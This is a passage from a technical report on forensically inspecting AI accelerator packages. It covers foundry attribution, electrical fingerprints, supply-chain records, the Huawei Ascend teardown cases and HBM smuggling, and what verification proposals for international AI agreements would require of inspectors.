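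The edges of a die are worth examining for foundry marks. The narrow strips between dies on a wafer usually contain test structures and alignment marks. Cutting the wafer destroys most of them, but fragments can remain along the die's edges. Because foundries often design these structures themselves, a fragment may help identify the manufacturer even when the only names on the die are those of the foundry's customer.

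### Features nobody made as labels

Physical features that depend on the manufacturing process are difficult to fake. SK hynix's D1a memory, for example, has bit lines 44.5 nm apart and word lines 39.5 nm apart. TechInsights also describes five layers of metal wiring (one aluminum, three copper and one tungsten). A counterfeiter would need an advanced memory factory to reproduce these features.

Measuring across many repeated features makes the calculated spacing more precise. If an analyst measures across 100 bit lines and the total is off by 10 nm, the spacing is off by only 0.1 nm. A 1 percent error in the microscope's scale is more serious because it changes the spacing by about 0.4 nm. The analyst should therefore photograph a calibration standard at the same settings.

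Equipment can also leave clues that rule out some factories. TechInsights reports that SK hynix used extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography for two layers of the D1a die. If an analyst can reliably tell from the pattern that EUV was used, the die can't have come from a factory without an EUV machine. A die made without EUV could still have come from a factory that has EUV machines, because such a factory may use older machines for many products.

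Assembly features, such as the joints, underfill and cutting marks that TechInsights examined in Micron's HBM3E, are more useful for identifying who built the stack or package. The shape of the TSVs can also help, because it depends on how the factory etched the holes. A saw typically leaves chipping and scratches along the die's edge, while a laser leaves melted material and a plasma etch leaves a smoother edge.

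Assembly features are weaker evidence than transistor dimensions because competing companies can buy the same underfill, solder and cutting machines, and one company can change suppliers between batches. Several matching features are more convincing than one, particularly if they come from different manufacturing steps. Even then, they identify a group of products, not a single unit. If the manufacturer kept samples from each batch, small differences in the polymer or solder might identify the batch, but this would need testing.

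### Identifying a process by comparison

To identify the process used to make a chip, an analyst cuts a cross-section, measures the transistors and wiring with an electron microscope, and compares the results with those from chips of known origin. *CRESS* (Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026) explains that measurements alone give only dimensions and materials, and that naming the process requires a database of other processes.

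Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, lists three key dimensions for an advanced logic process. Fin pitch is the spacing of the thin silicon ridges that form the transistors, contacted poly pitch is the spacing of the transistor gates, and metal 2 pitch is the spacing of wires in the second metal layer. One simple way to compare a sample with a reference is to calculate

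D² = Σ [(x − r) / s]²

where x is a measured dimension, r is the same dimension in the reference and s is the normal spread from measurement error and manufacturing variation. If the errors are independent and the sample really matches, D² for three dimensions averages 3 and exceeds 11.3 only about 1 percent of the time.

The analyst also needs a rule for when to reject every reference process, because one process in the database will always be the closest, even if the correct one is missing. A large D² for all of them suggests an unknown process but doesn't identify its developer.

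TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* reported that SMIC, China's largest foundry, appeared to have made a Bitcoin mining chip with 7 nm technology. According to TechInsights' *How SMIC joined the ranks of Intel, TSMC, and Samsung*, the most advanced SMIC process the firm had seen before was 14 nm, so it had no earlier SMIC chip to match this one with. Dimensions alone therefore could not have established that SMIC made the chip, and the attribution had to depend partly on other information, such as marks on the die or knowledge of the supply chain.

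The chip also shows why a close copy is difficult to identify. PhoneArena's *China's largest foundry raises alarm with production of basic 7nm SoCs* quotes TechInsights' initial view that the process was "a close copy" of TSMC's 7 nm process. TechInsights' *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment* later reported many similarities between the two. But Jones compared the same SMIC process with TSMC's 10 nm process and found identical gate and wire spacings. Only the fin pitch differed, and SMIC's was larger.

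An analyst who measured only the gates and wires could therefore have attributed the SMIC chip to TSMC. The fin pitch differed in this case, but a closer copy might match on all three measurements. The analyst would then have to compare materials, the shapes of etched features and standard circuit blocks, and might still not be sure. This matters for Huawei's Ascend accelerators, where an analyst has to tell TSMC dies from SMIC dies.

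A reference chip also needs a reliable history. Kimura, Waite and colleagues (2021) point out in *Applied Failure Analysis Tools and Techniques Toward Integrated Circuit Trust and Assurance* that designers usually can't observe how a foundry makes their chips, and that they have no trusted physical reference once a design goes into manufacturing. If an inspection agency buys its reference chips on the open market and one has a false label, every later match with that chip repeats the error. References supplied directly by the foundry are better, especially if another laboratory holds samples from a different source.

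### Electrical fingerprints of intact chips

A working chip's electrical characteristics also depend on how it was made. *Silicon Dating* (2020) explains that maximum frequency, operating current and minimum voltage can differ enough between manufacturing processes to expose a counterfeit, provided the inspector has a profile of known genuine chips for comparison. These measurements are much worse at detecting wear. The best non-destructive method of this type correctly classified only 19.2 percent of recycled microcontrollers, so it isn't suitable for estimating a chip's age.

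Talukder and colleagues identified memory modules by the errors they produce when read too quickly. They read data from 25 modules made by Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, allowing only 5 nanoseconds for a step that normally takes 10 to 15. They then trained software to recognize each product's error pattern, using a single module of that product. In the four product groups that worked as expected, the software accepted at least 60 percent of the memory pages from any genuine module and at most 26 percent of those from any other group.

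A fifth group contained two Micron modules with the same label, but the software trained on one accepted none of the pages from the other. Their circuit boards had different layouts, and Talukder and colleagues concluded that the second module was either fake or mislabeled. The test can detect a problem but doesn't always reveal its cause.

Part of the fingerprint may come from the board and not from the memory dies. The software could separate two of the SK hynix groups in the sample that had the same part number and differed only in the version of the board and its stored settings. The modules were also DDR3, an older type. An inspector who wanted to try this on HBM would need control over the memory timing in the accelerator, which the manufacturer may not allow. The method also can't detect extra chips from the same foundry, so it doesn't help with undeclared production.

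*ChipletQuake* (Monfared, Safa and Tajik, 2025) describes a single fingerprint for several chiplets and their interposer. Circuits on one trusted chiplet draw current at a series of frequencies, which disturbs the voltage in the power wiring that all the chiplets share. The size of the disturbance depends on the impedance of that wiring and everything connected to it. Sensors on the trusted chiplet measure the voltage by its effect on how fast electrical signals travel, and software compares the result with a signature recorded when the package was known to be good.

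They tested this on an AMD FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure, with three logic chiplets and HBM in one package. Using 32 measuring blocks on one chiplet, they could detect a small malicious addition to an encryption circuit on the neighboring chiplet and tell apart two layouts of the same circuit on the chiplet beyond it. Repeated measurements of an unchanged design stayed within the limit for a match.

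The evidence about the interposer is less direct. Monfared and colleagues imitated tampering by changing the number of connections in use between two chiplets from 129 to 133, but the interposer itself stayed the same. They made all these changes by reconfiguring the FPGA, without physically replacing a chiplet, so the tests don't establish how much the signature normally varies between packages.

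A GPU can't be reconfigured this way, so its designer would have to build in the sensors, and someone would have to record a signature for each package before it left the factory. An inspector could then check whether the package had changed since then. A match would not identify who made the dies unless the original record did. The measurement needs working power connections through the substrate, interposer and chiplets, so the inspector has to make it before taking the package apart. Even removing the lid could change the signature slightly by changing the temperature or bending the package.

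### What each step of opening destroys

The table is for an inspector who keeps every removed part. A dash means the step does not affect that evidence, because the evidence is already gone or stored separately.

| Evidence | Lid removal | Polymer removal | Die separation | Thinning from the back | Delayering | What to record first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print on the lid | Lost if milled | – | – | – | – | Photographs of the lid |
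| Print on the substrate | Survives | At risk | Lost if milled from below | Survives | Survives | Photographs of both sides |
| Marks on the backs of dies and stacks | At risk | Survive | Survive on dies that are kept | Lost | – | Photographs before and after cleaning |
| Stored identifiers | At risk | At risk | Normal access lost | At risk | Lost | All readable registers, with power on |
| Electrical fingerprint | May change | May change | Lost | At risk | Lost | Measurements, temperature and voltage |
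| Molding compound and underfill | Survive | Lost where treated | Underfill damaged | Survive | Survive | Small samples, stored separately |
| Microbumps | Survive | May melt or deform | Broken or destroyed | Survive | At risk beneath the die | X-ray scan and a small cross-section |
| Cutting marks on die edges | Survive | Become visible | At risk | Partly lost | Lost | Images of all four edges |
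| Names and codes in die metal | Survive | Survive | Survive on dies that are kept | Lost if the cut reaches them | Lost layer by layer | An image of every layer |
| Transistor and cell dimensions | Survive | Survive | Survive on dies that are kept | At risk near the circuitry | Lost layer by layer | A cross-section of one corner |
| Which parts belonged together | Survives | Survives | Lost | – | – | Numbered photographs and a full scan |

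Separating the dies affects most kinds of evidence more seriously than any other step. Until then, the inspector may still be able to power the package. Afterward, only notes and photographs connect a loose part to a particular accelerator, so each part should go into its own numbered container, with a record of who handled it.

Removing the polymer can also erase signs that someone opened the package earlier. Anyone who rebuilt a chip's fuses with an ion beam had to expose the die and then cover it again. nacicankaya suggests looking for acid residue and mismatched materials, but found no published demonstration that residue reveals this kind of tampering. An inspector who suspects tampering should sample the original surface before using plasma or washing the package.

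### Records that connect an identifier to a factory

An inspector who reads the register holding an HBM stack's serial number may learn, for example, that Samsung made the stack in week 20 of 2024, but not which wafers its dies came from or whether Samsung declared them. The inspector needs the manufacturer's records to find that out.

Memory makers have a commercial reason to keep detailed records, since one bad die can ruin a stack. In an interview with Semiconductor Engineering, Aftkhar Aslam, the head of the data-analysis company yieldWerx, described software that links every memory die in a stack to its wafer lot, its burn-in (early stress test) history and measurements of how accurately it was bonded. Such records could link the serial number of a 12-layer stack to the histories of all 13 dies, including the base die.

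The records of a whole accelerator's history are probably spread across several companies. The foundry knows which wafer the GPU came from, the memory maker knows the history of each stack, and the package assembler knows which parts went together. An inspector needs all of these records and a way to match the numbers in one with those in another.

No common traceability system exists yet. NIST's *Semiconductor Traceability and Provenance Workshop* reports that chip companies and others had named traceability their top priority in 2025. *Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST* (Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi, 2026) summarizes the workshop that followed in January 2026. Participants were willing to agree on standards, but few wanted to replace their internal systems and many were reluctant to expose proprietary data. They also thought packages with chiplets from several vendors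 made the problem more urgent. NIST planned to start on a prototype in mid-2026 and probably discuss its progress at a workshop in spring 2027.

Cost is another obstacle. The trade association SIA (2025) warned that companies would have to collect and securely store an immense volume of data. An inspection system for AI accelerators would cover far fewer products than one for all semiconductors, so it could start with a short list of required data, such as the die ID, wafer lot, factory, date and package ID.

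Records can also be false. *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* (2022) warns that a foundry may refuse to share its data and that an insider could insert false test results. In SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* (2026), an account of an industry talk, Prabhu Jayanna of AMD recommends protecting records with cryptography and using independent auditors. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single technique provides enough protection.

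nacicankaya proposes that TSMC protect its existing list of chip IDs with a Merkle tree. Software converts each ID into a short code called a hash, combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains. TSMC would publish only that final hash, which reveals none of the IDs. If someone later changed an entry, the recalculated hash would no longer match. For a list of ten million chips, TSMC could prove that a particular ID was on it by revealing about 24 other hashes.

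An inspector looking for undeclared chips also needs proof that an ID is missing from the list. A basic Merkle tree doesn't provide this, but one with the IDs in numerical order can, because TSMC could reveal the entries on either side of the missing ID and show that they are adjacent. Neither version proves that the original list was complete. nacicankaya considers a false original list unlikely for chips already made, since TSMC would have had to hide production before governments had much reason to ask it to. That argument is weaker for chips made after an inspection agreement begins.

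A factory could also give undeclared chips the same IDs as declared ones. Suppose it declares 10,000 chips and secretly makes another 1,000. If the extra chips have unlisted IDs, a random inspection of 1 percent of the chips should find about ten of them. If they have copied IDs, inspectors will notice only when both chips with the same ID are in the sample. A 1 percent sample would contain 0.1 such pairs on average, and inspectors would have to examine about 10 percent of the chips to find ten pairs. Inspectors should therefore keep every ID they read and compare it with IDs from earlier inspections, including those at other sites.

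## Case reports from Huawei's Ascend accelerators

The Chinese technology company Huawei designs AI accelerators called Ascend. Since 2020, US rules have barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei without a license, so it matters legally who made the dies in an Ascend package and when. TechInsights opened the Ascend 910B in 2024 and the 910C in 2025, and found dies from companies that said they had stopped supplying Huawei years earlier.

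### A TSMC die in the Ascend 910B

Photographs of the 910B's die had circulated before the teardown. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* compared them with photographs of the original Ascend 910 and attributed the newer die to SMIC. The 910B had fewer cores and a noticeably different layout, which shows it was a new design, but layout alone isn't enough to identify the factory that made it.

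TechInsights then took apart at least one 910B and found a die made by TSMC. Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) attributed this to people who requested anonymity because the teardown report wasn't public. TechInsights declined to comment at the time but later confirmed that it had analyzed the 910B's package and die (TechInsights, 2025).

The public accounts don't explain how TechInsights recognized TSMC's work, but the company had good references for comparison. It had already studied SMIC's 7 nm process in a Bitcoin mining chip, and TechInsights' *Featured Report Analysis* describes its examination of the original Ascend 910, which TSMC made on its N7+ process.

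A TSMC die in the 910B did not prove a violation, because Huawei had stockpiled TSMC chips before the restrictions tightened. In late 2023 it released a laptop with a TSMC processor from that period, and the 910B's die could in principle have been old stock too. Bloomberg reported that it was unclear how and when Huawei had obtained the dies, or whether it had designed the 910B before the sanctions.

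The companies' statements didn't settle this. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020. Huawei said it had not produced any chips through TSMC since the US changed its rules that year, and that it had "never launched the 910B chip." But the Chinese company Iflytek had unveiled a server product containing the chip in August 2023, and Baidu had ordered more than 1,000 units.

### How the die led to Sophgo

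Once the teardown had identified TSMC as the foundry, the customer could be identified from TSMC's orders. Reuters' *TSMC could face $1 billion or more fine from US probe* cites two people familiar with the matter, who said the die matched a chip that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC has the layout of every chip it manufactures, so it could presumably compare photographs of the die with its customers' designs.

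TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo after the finding. In November 2024, the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping China any chips that were made with 7 nm or more advanced technology and could be used for AI. In January 2025, the department put Sophgo on the Entity List, its list of companies subject to trade restrictions. Sophgo denied ever having a direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Biden administration adds 16 new companies to Entity List*.

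The official explanation is more cautious than many accounts of the case. The Federal Register notice (2025) lists Sophgo partly because it and related companies "pose a risk of diversion to Huawei." Such a risk is enough to justify restricting a company, but it doesn't establish that Sophgo delivered these particular dies. In a press release, BIS, the Commerce Department bureau responsible for export controls, also announced tighter reporting on newer chip customers. This addressed the weak point in the case, because TSMC could recognize its own die but apparently hadn't known where it would end up.

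As of April 2025, the US government had taken no public action against TSMC. Reuters reported that a penalty could reach $1 billion or more, since the rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) treated this possible penalty as settled when they wrote that month, in the SemiAnalysis article *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, that TSMC was already being fined $1 billion.

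The article also put Huawei's purchases through Sophgo at about $500 million. A fine of twice that amount would be $1 billion, so the two figures are consistent, but they may not be independent. In ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right*, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis called a similar figure for Huawei's wafers an allegation that he had not been able to validate personally.

### Two memory suppliers in the Ascend 910C

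The 910C contains two 910B dies in one package. TechInsights announced in August 2025 that it had received a 910C and finished its first analyses. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported in October that TechInsights had examined multiple samples and concluded that TSMC made the logic dies. The memory was HBM2E, an older generation, made by Samsung in one sample and SK hynix in another.

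TSMC told Bloomberg that the dies appeared to be the kind TechInsights had analyzed in October 2024, not a newer product, and that it had halted manufacturing and shipments of that chip "since then." This statement is better evidence of when the dies were made than anything in the published teardown results. A die from 2021 and a die from 2024 would look the same under a microscope if TSMC had used the same masks and process for both. TSMC's statement implies that it was still making the chip in 2024, four years after it stopped supplying Huawei directly, so old stock from before the sanctions can't be the whole explanation.

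SK hynix said it had ended all transactions with Huawei after the 2020 restrictions. Samsung said it complied with US export rules and had no business relationship with the entities named in those rules. Huawei did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment, which came during a national holiday.

These denials are compatible with the teardown, because a memory stack can pass through several companies before it reaches an accelerator. Until December 2024, US rules placed no general restriction on HBM sales to China. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), the rule issued that month covered all HBM stacks then in production. Before it took effect, another Chinese company could have bought the memory and passed it on to Huawei.

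The manufacturing date recorded in each memory stack could help establish when this happened. A stack made in 2025 could not have come from a stockpile built before the December 2024 rule. An earlier date would not settle the question, because someone could have stored the stack for months before exporting it. Bloomberg reported no manufacturing dates and said it was unclear when and how Huawei had obtained the memory.

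### How many packages an inspector should open

An inspector who had opened only one of those two samples would have missed a memory supplier, and estimates of Huawei's stockpile suggest that this can easily happen. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that China acquired 13 million HBM stacks and that Samsung directly provided 11.4 million of them, or 88 percent. If Huawei used memory in those proportions and never mixed suppliers within a package, a random 910C would have an 88 percent chance of containing Samsung memory. An inspector would have to open 23 packages for a 95 percent chance of finding memory from another supplier.

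TechInsights found memory from both suppliers, apparently in far fewer samples. That may have been luck, or SK hynix's share may be larger than estimated. Huawei could also have mixed suppliers within a package. A 910C's 128 GB of memory takes eight stacks of 16 GB each, and Bloomberg didn't report whether TechInsights had identified all eight.

Patel and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that the US government, TechInsights and others had acquired 910B and 910C units, and that all of them used TSMC logic dies. By September, they were reporting that Huawei's production also included logic dies from SMIC. Both statements can be true if few units were sampled or the SMIC dies came later.

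If n randomly chosen packages all contain TSMC dies, the share with dies from another foundry could still be as high as

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

before a result that uniform would become less than 5 percent likely.

| Packages opened, all with TSMC dies | Largest share from other foundries still plausible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |

The samples were probably not random either. A teardown firm opens what it can buy, and several units from the same seller may come from one production batch. An inspector should try to get packages from different data centers and with different date codes, even if that means opening fewer from each.

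### Where the figure of nearly three million dies comes from

Teardowns can't show how many dies Huawei has. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, told Reuters that TSMC had made nearly three million chips matching Sophgo's design and that they had likely ended up with Huawei. SemiAnalysis puts the number at 2.9 million. TrendForce reports a lower figure from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank whose sources said TSMC had produced more than two million.

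TSMC's records could settle the matter. According to the research group Epoch AI, each 910C logic die measures about 665 mm². Roughly 80 dies of that size fit on a 300 mm wafer, so 2.9 million dies would have required at least 36,000 wafers. A foundry has to track and bill for that many wafers, regardless of how the customer plans to use them.

Teardowns could still help test the estimates. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Those accelerators need about 2 million logic dies, counting two for each 910C and one for each of the others. If a fifth of the packages fail during assembly, as Epoch AI assumes, Huawei would need about 2.5 million.

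A stockpile of 2.9 million dies would therefore have lasted through 2025, while one only slightly above 2 million would have run out before the end of the year. In the second case, many 910Cs assembled in late 2025 should contain SMIC dies. An inspector could test for this by opening a few dozen packages from those months. The test would be less clear if Huawei had been using both supplies all along, and it depends on shipment figures that are estimates.

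### Memory taken out of other packages

The December 2024 rule left a gap that makes memory harder to trace. It controls HBM sold by itself, but whether it controls a package that combines HBM with a processor depends mainly on the processor's performance. In April 2025, Patel and colleagues reported that companies were using this gap to get Samsung's HBM2E into China. By their account, the distributor CoAsia Electronics shipped the memory to the chip design company Faraday, which had it packaged beside a cheap 16 nm logic die. Buyers in China could then desolder the memory and reuse it.

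SemiAnalysis suspected that the packages contained very weak, low-temperature solder to make the stacks easy to remove, but it wrote "we think" and did not base the claim on opening a package. The idea is physically plausible. Tin-bismuth, a common low-temperature solder, melts at about 138 °C, so a technician could melt it and lift off the stack while the ordinary solder inside the stack stayed solid. The packager would also have had to leave out the underfill or use a weak one.

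The evidence for the trade is mostly financial. SemiAnalysis pointed to a jump in CoAsia's revenue after the controls began. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that they believed this route was no longer in use, since revenue had returned to normal. Epoch AI uses CoAsia's and Faraday's above-normal revenue to estimate how much memory reached China, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte. It rightly calls the result highly speculative, since a company's sales can rise for many reasons.

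A second account, *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026), appeared in November 2026 and summarizes an investigation by the technology news site The Information, which spoke to smugglers and Huawei customers. One smuggler runs a chip design firm whose processors are too weak for data centers. Packaging companies in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach Samsung and SK hynix memory to them, and couriers carry the packages from Hong Kong into mainland China. Workshops heat the packages until the solder softens, lift off the memory and throw away the processors.

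Many stacks crack or warp in the process. This is consistent with laboratory findings on heating damp memory stacks, but less consistent with packages designed for easy separation. The packagers may be using ordinary solder and underfill, or the workshops may be careless. Current prices make the losses easier to tolerate. A Shenzhen broker told The Information that an HBM3E unit now costs about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier.

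The two accounts agree on the basic method, though The Information's sources could have read the earlier one. Stan quotes TechRadar's objection that the newer report relies heavily on anonymous dealers and gives no shipment volumes, seizures, company names or failure rates. Samsung and SK hynix told The Information that they comply with export rules. Neither account includes a laboratory examination of a decoy package or a recovered stack inside an Ascend, so the practice is plausible but has not been physically confirmed.

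If workshops are reusing memory from other packages in Ascend accelerators, an inspector can no longer assume that a package's parts have been together since they were new. The date code on an Ascend package would show when the Ascend was assembled, not when or how the memory entered China. The memory's original package would have provided that information, but the workshop would have discarded its substrate, processor and printed codes.

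The stack would still have its electronic serial number. If Samsung's records showed that it had sold that stack for use in another company's product, the inspector would have strong evidence of reuse and a lead to follow. Microscopy could add weaker clues, such as traces of bismuth in the joints, two kinds of underfill on the edge of the base die, or cracks from an earlier removal. Bismuth alone would prove little, because the Ascend's assembler could also have used a low-temperature solder that contains it. These physical clues are at the bottom edge of the stack, where plasma and desoldering do the most damage, so the inspector should cut a small cross-section there before removing anything.

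### Newer Ascends and Chinese-made memory

Huawei's newer accelerators are supposed to depend less on foreign dies, but there is little physical evidence of this yet. As of early December 2026, no English-language teardown of an Ascend 950 appears to have been published, though one may exist in Chinese or in a private report. China has also made such work harder for TechInsights, the firm with the most experience. Bloomberg Law's *China Blacklists Researcher That Exposed Huawei Chip Secrets* (2025) reports that the government barred TechInsights from doing business with organizations or individuals in China six days after Bloomberg published the 910C findings.

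TrendForce's *Huawei Debuts Atlas 350 on Ascend 950PR with In-house HBM* covers the chip's launch in March 2026 and describes its memory as HBM made in-house. Epoch AI thinks the memory probably isn't HBM, because the modules in a purported photograph of the package are too far from the compute dies for HBM, and the chip has only half the memory bandwidth of the 910C. It suggests that the modules contain something closer to LPDDR, the cheaper memory used in phones and laptops. This interpretation is reasonable, but the photograph may not be genuine. A cross-section of one module would give a much firmer answer by showing whether it has a base die and TSVs.

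Analysts are at least better prepared to identify the logic dies. Epoch AI reports that SMIC makes the Ascend 950's compute dies on its N+3 process, and in June 2026 SemiAnalysis published a teardown of a Huawei phone chip made on the same process. Analysts could use measurements from that chip as a reference for the Ascend 950 if they allow for differences between a phone chip and a large accelerator.

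Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* covers a teardown of a phone chip that is Huawei's first processor with stacked logic. Epoch AI expects this kind of stacking to reach the Ascend line in 2030. An inspector would then have to get through hybrid bonds, as in AMD's MI300, to examine both logic dies, but could practice on phone chips first.

Chinese-made HBM is only beginning to appear. Epoch AI estimates that the memory makers CXMT and XMC will supply enough HBM for about 240,000 units of the Ascend 950DT in 2026. The Information reports that Huawei has told some customers to expect mostly Samsung and SK hynix memory in the next flagship, the 960DT, and has asked some to find the memory themselves. If so, two 960DTs from different customers could contain memory of different provenance, so an inspector should sample each customer's units separately.

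Huawei is also designing its own HBM. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reports that it will have twice the data-pin density of the memory Samsung and SK hynix now mass-produce. *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026) gives the title of the paper Huawei plans to present in February 2027, which describes five layers joined by wafer-on-wafer hybrid bonding. The planned paper is not evidence that the memory is in production.

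If Huawei does put this memory into accelerators, an inspector will have no polymer between the bonded layers to use as a clue. Because the design is custom, it might also lack the standard register that identifies the maker and date. The inspector would then have to identify the memory by comparing the dies themselves with a reference sample from Huawei or its supplier.

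## What proposals for international chip inspections would need from an opened package

Several groups have proposed international agreements that would limit AI training or chip production. These agreements need some way to check what a factory makes, but few of the proposals explain how an inspector would examine the chip itself. The inspector would also have to convince the government whose chips are in question, whereas TechInsights needed neither Huawei's permission to open an Ascend 910C nor its acceptance of the result.

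### What the proposals ask of inspectors

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California organization that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, has published several of these proposals. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, suggest inspecting chip factories to check that they stay below a production limit or make only authorized designs. They rate the readiness of this measure as medium, meaning it would take significant effort to implement, but they give no method for examining a chip. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would have inspectors count the chips in data centers and install cameras to make sure none leave. Both approaches depend on inspectors being able to recognize a chip, but *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*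 warns that the label on a package can't establish what is inside.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty. Monitoring would start where chips are made, but the draft leaves the inspection methods to an annex. Notes to a treaty article on the website If Anyone Builds It assume that inspectors can easily tell current AI chips from others by their large HBM capacity and their circuits for multiplying matrices. Scher and colleagues, however, see no sharp line between AI chips and other advanced chips, so their draft relies on computing capacity instead.

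An X-ray scan would show the HBM, but inspectors would have to image the logic die to find the matrix circuits. Neither sign works in every case. The decoy packages that reportedly carried memory into China had HBM beside a weak processor, and the memory in Huawei's Ascend 950PR may not be HBM at all.

The draft treaty contains two definitions that a physical examination could test. It defines advanced chips as those made on a 28 nm process or a more advanced one. Chipmakers switched to transistors with fins at about 22 nm, so fins in a cross-section show that a logic die meets this definition. Memory is harder to classify because memory makers name their processes differently. The draft also requires monitoring of any networked cluster with more memory than sixteen Nvidia H100s, which have 1,280 GB in total. Nvidia's B300 has eight stacks of 36 GB, so five B300s would exceed the limit.

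Two other proposals are designed to avoid examining the silicon. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early plan for monitoring AI training, relies on each chip having a permanent ID and logging its own use. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on MIRI's website, would have inspectors check that monitoring devices are wired and installed correctly, without inspecting the silicon in depth.

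Ilhan and colleagues at Oxford look more closely at manufacturing and list possible attacks from design to fabrication. They propose reserving the strictest checks for the most critical chips and having neutral third parties carry them out. Their abstract doesn't specify whether those checks would include opening packages.

### Delayering a random sample

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to verify an agreement, one of which uses security features built into the AI chips. A government that distrusts the chips' designer and manufacturer needs to know that those features work as described. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest destructively analysing a random sample of chips by delayering them, imaging every layer and checking that the circuit matches the design the maker disclosed.

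This tests the design but not the origin, so a die from an undeclared production run would pass because its circuit is correct. Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned layout with the design files as an open research problem, and the designer might have to reveal valuable trade secrets.

Speed is another difficulty, since a modern chip can have up to 100 layers. Baker and colleagues propose using a separate copy of the chip for each layer, so that a laboratory can image all the layers at once. They acknowledge that this would destroy more chips. If a factory has altered one chip in 100, an inspector has to examine about 300 randomly chosen chips for a 95 percent chance of finding an altered one. If the laboratory images only one layer of each chip, and the alteration is visible in only one layer, the inspector needs about 300 chips for every layer, or 30,000 for a chip with 100 layers.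 At $30,000 per chip, the price Baker and colleagues assume for an H100, the cost of the chips rises from $9 million to $900 million.

Checking only a small part of the chip, such as its security circuits, would save time without using more chips. Inspectors could also save time and money by opening only suspicious chips. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026), which uses drone electronics as its example, calls X-ray tomography and delayering too slow and expensive to use on every device. It recommends quick automated screening for most devices and full forensic work for very few. For accelerators, the quick screening could be reading the chips' IDs and comparing them with the manufacturer's list.

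### A worked example with two packages

Suppose an inspector receives two Nvidia B300-class packages that look identical. Each has two logic dies and eight HBM stacks, and each stack has 12 memory dies on a base die. That makes 2 + 8 × 13 = 106 dies per package, not counting the interposer and the silicon bridges inside it.

The inspector opens package A from below to see the codes and outer wiring on a logic die, and package B from above to see the transistors and the interposer. The inspector opens only half of each package, which holds one logic die and its memory stacks (assuming four per die), and keeps the other half intact for a second examination.

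| Step | Package | What the inspector learns | What nobody can check afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read all identifiers with the power on | Both | IDs of four logic dies; maker, date and serial number of 16 memory stacks | Nothing lost |
| 2. Scan with X-rays and ultrasound | Both | Arrangement of the dies, warping, larger cracks | Nothing lost if the X-ray dose is low |
| 3. Remove the lid and take polymer samples | Both | Marks on the backs of the dies, composition of the polymer | Whether someone had replaced the lid before |
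| 4. Cut a small cross-section at a corner of one logic die | B | Transistor dimensions, thickness of every layer | The circuitry at the cut, and possibly the package's electrical behavior |
| 5. Mill away the substrate on one side | A | Condition of the C4 bumps | Any ID or measurement that requires power |
| 6. Mill through the interposer and clear the underfill | A | Names, codes and outer wiring of one logic die; undersides of four base dies | The interposer, bridges and microbumps on that side |
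| 7. Cut out one memory stack and section it | A | Number of dies, their thickness, the joints and the filling | The circuitry that the grinder removed |
| 8. Thin and delayer one logic die from the back | B | The layout of every layer | The die, including its stored ID |
| 9. Clear the underfill where the die was | B | The top of the interposer | The joints between the die and the interposer |
| 10. Cut out one memory stack and section it | B | Whether its construction matches the stack from package A | The circuitry that the grinder removed |

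The inspector makes the corner cut in package B first so that its measurements can guide the milling of package A. The rest of B's logic die should stay intact until the work on package A has succeeded. If the mill goes too deep and destroys the codes on A's die, the inspector can turn package B over and try again.

Step 6 is the most likely to fail, because Nvidia has demonstrated large-area adaptive milling only on the thicker layer of C4 bumps, and the B300's CoWoS-L interposer will wear unevenly. In step 9, the operator has to stop the plasma before it attacks the interposer's polymer.

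After all ten steps, the inspector has seen 31 of the 212 dies directly, or about 15 percent. Seventeen are in package A (one logic die, four base dies and the 12 memory dies above one of those base dies), and 14 are in package B (one logic die and the 13 dies of one stack). The inspector knows the rest only from scans and electronic registers. Because different Ascend 910C samples contained memory from different suppliers, reading the registers of all 16 stacks matters more than sectioning a third stack.

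### What the two packages can answer

| Question | Evidence from the two packages | What else the inspector needs |
|---|---|---|
| How many dies are there, and how are they arranged? | Scans of both packages, sections of two stacks | Finer scans to count the dies in the other 14 stacks |
| Is the logic process 28 nm or more advanced? | Transistors in cross-section | Nothing |
| Which company's process is it? | Dimensions of the transistors and wiring | Reference dies of known origin |
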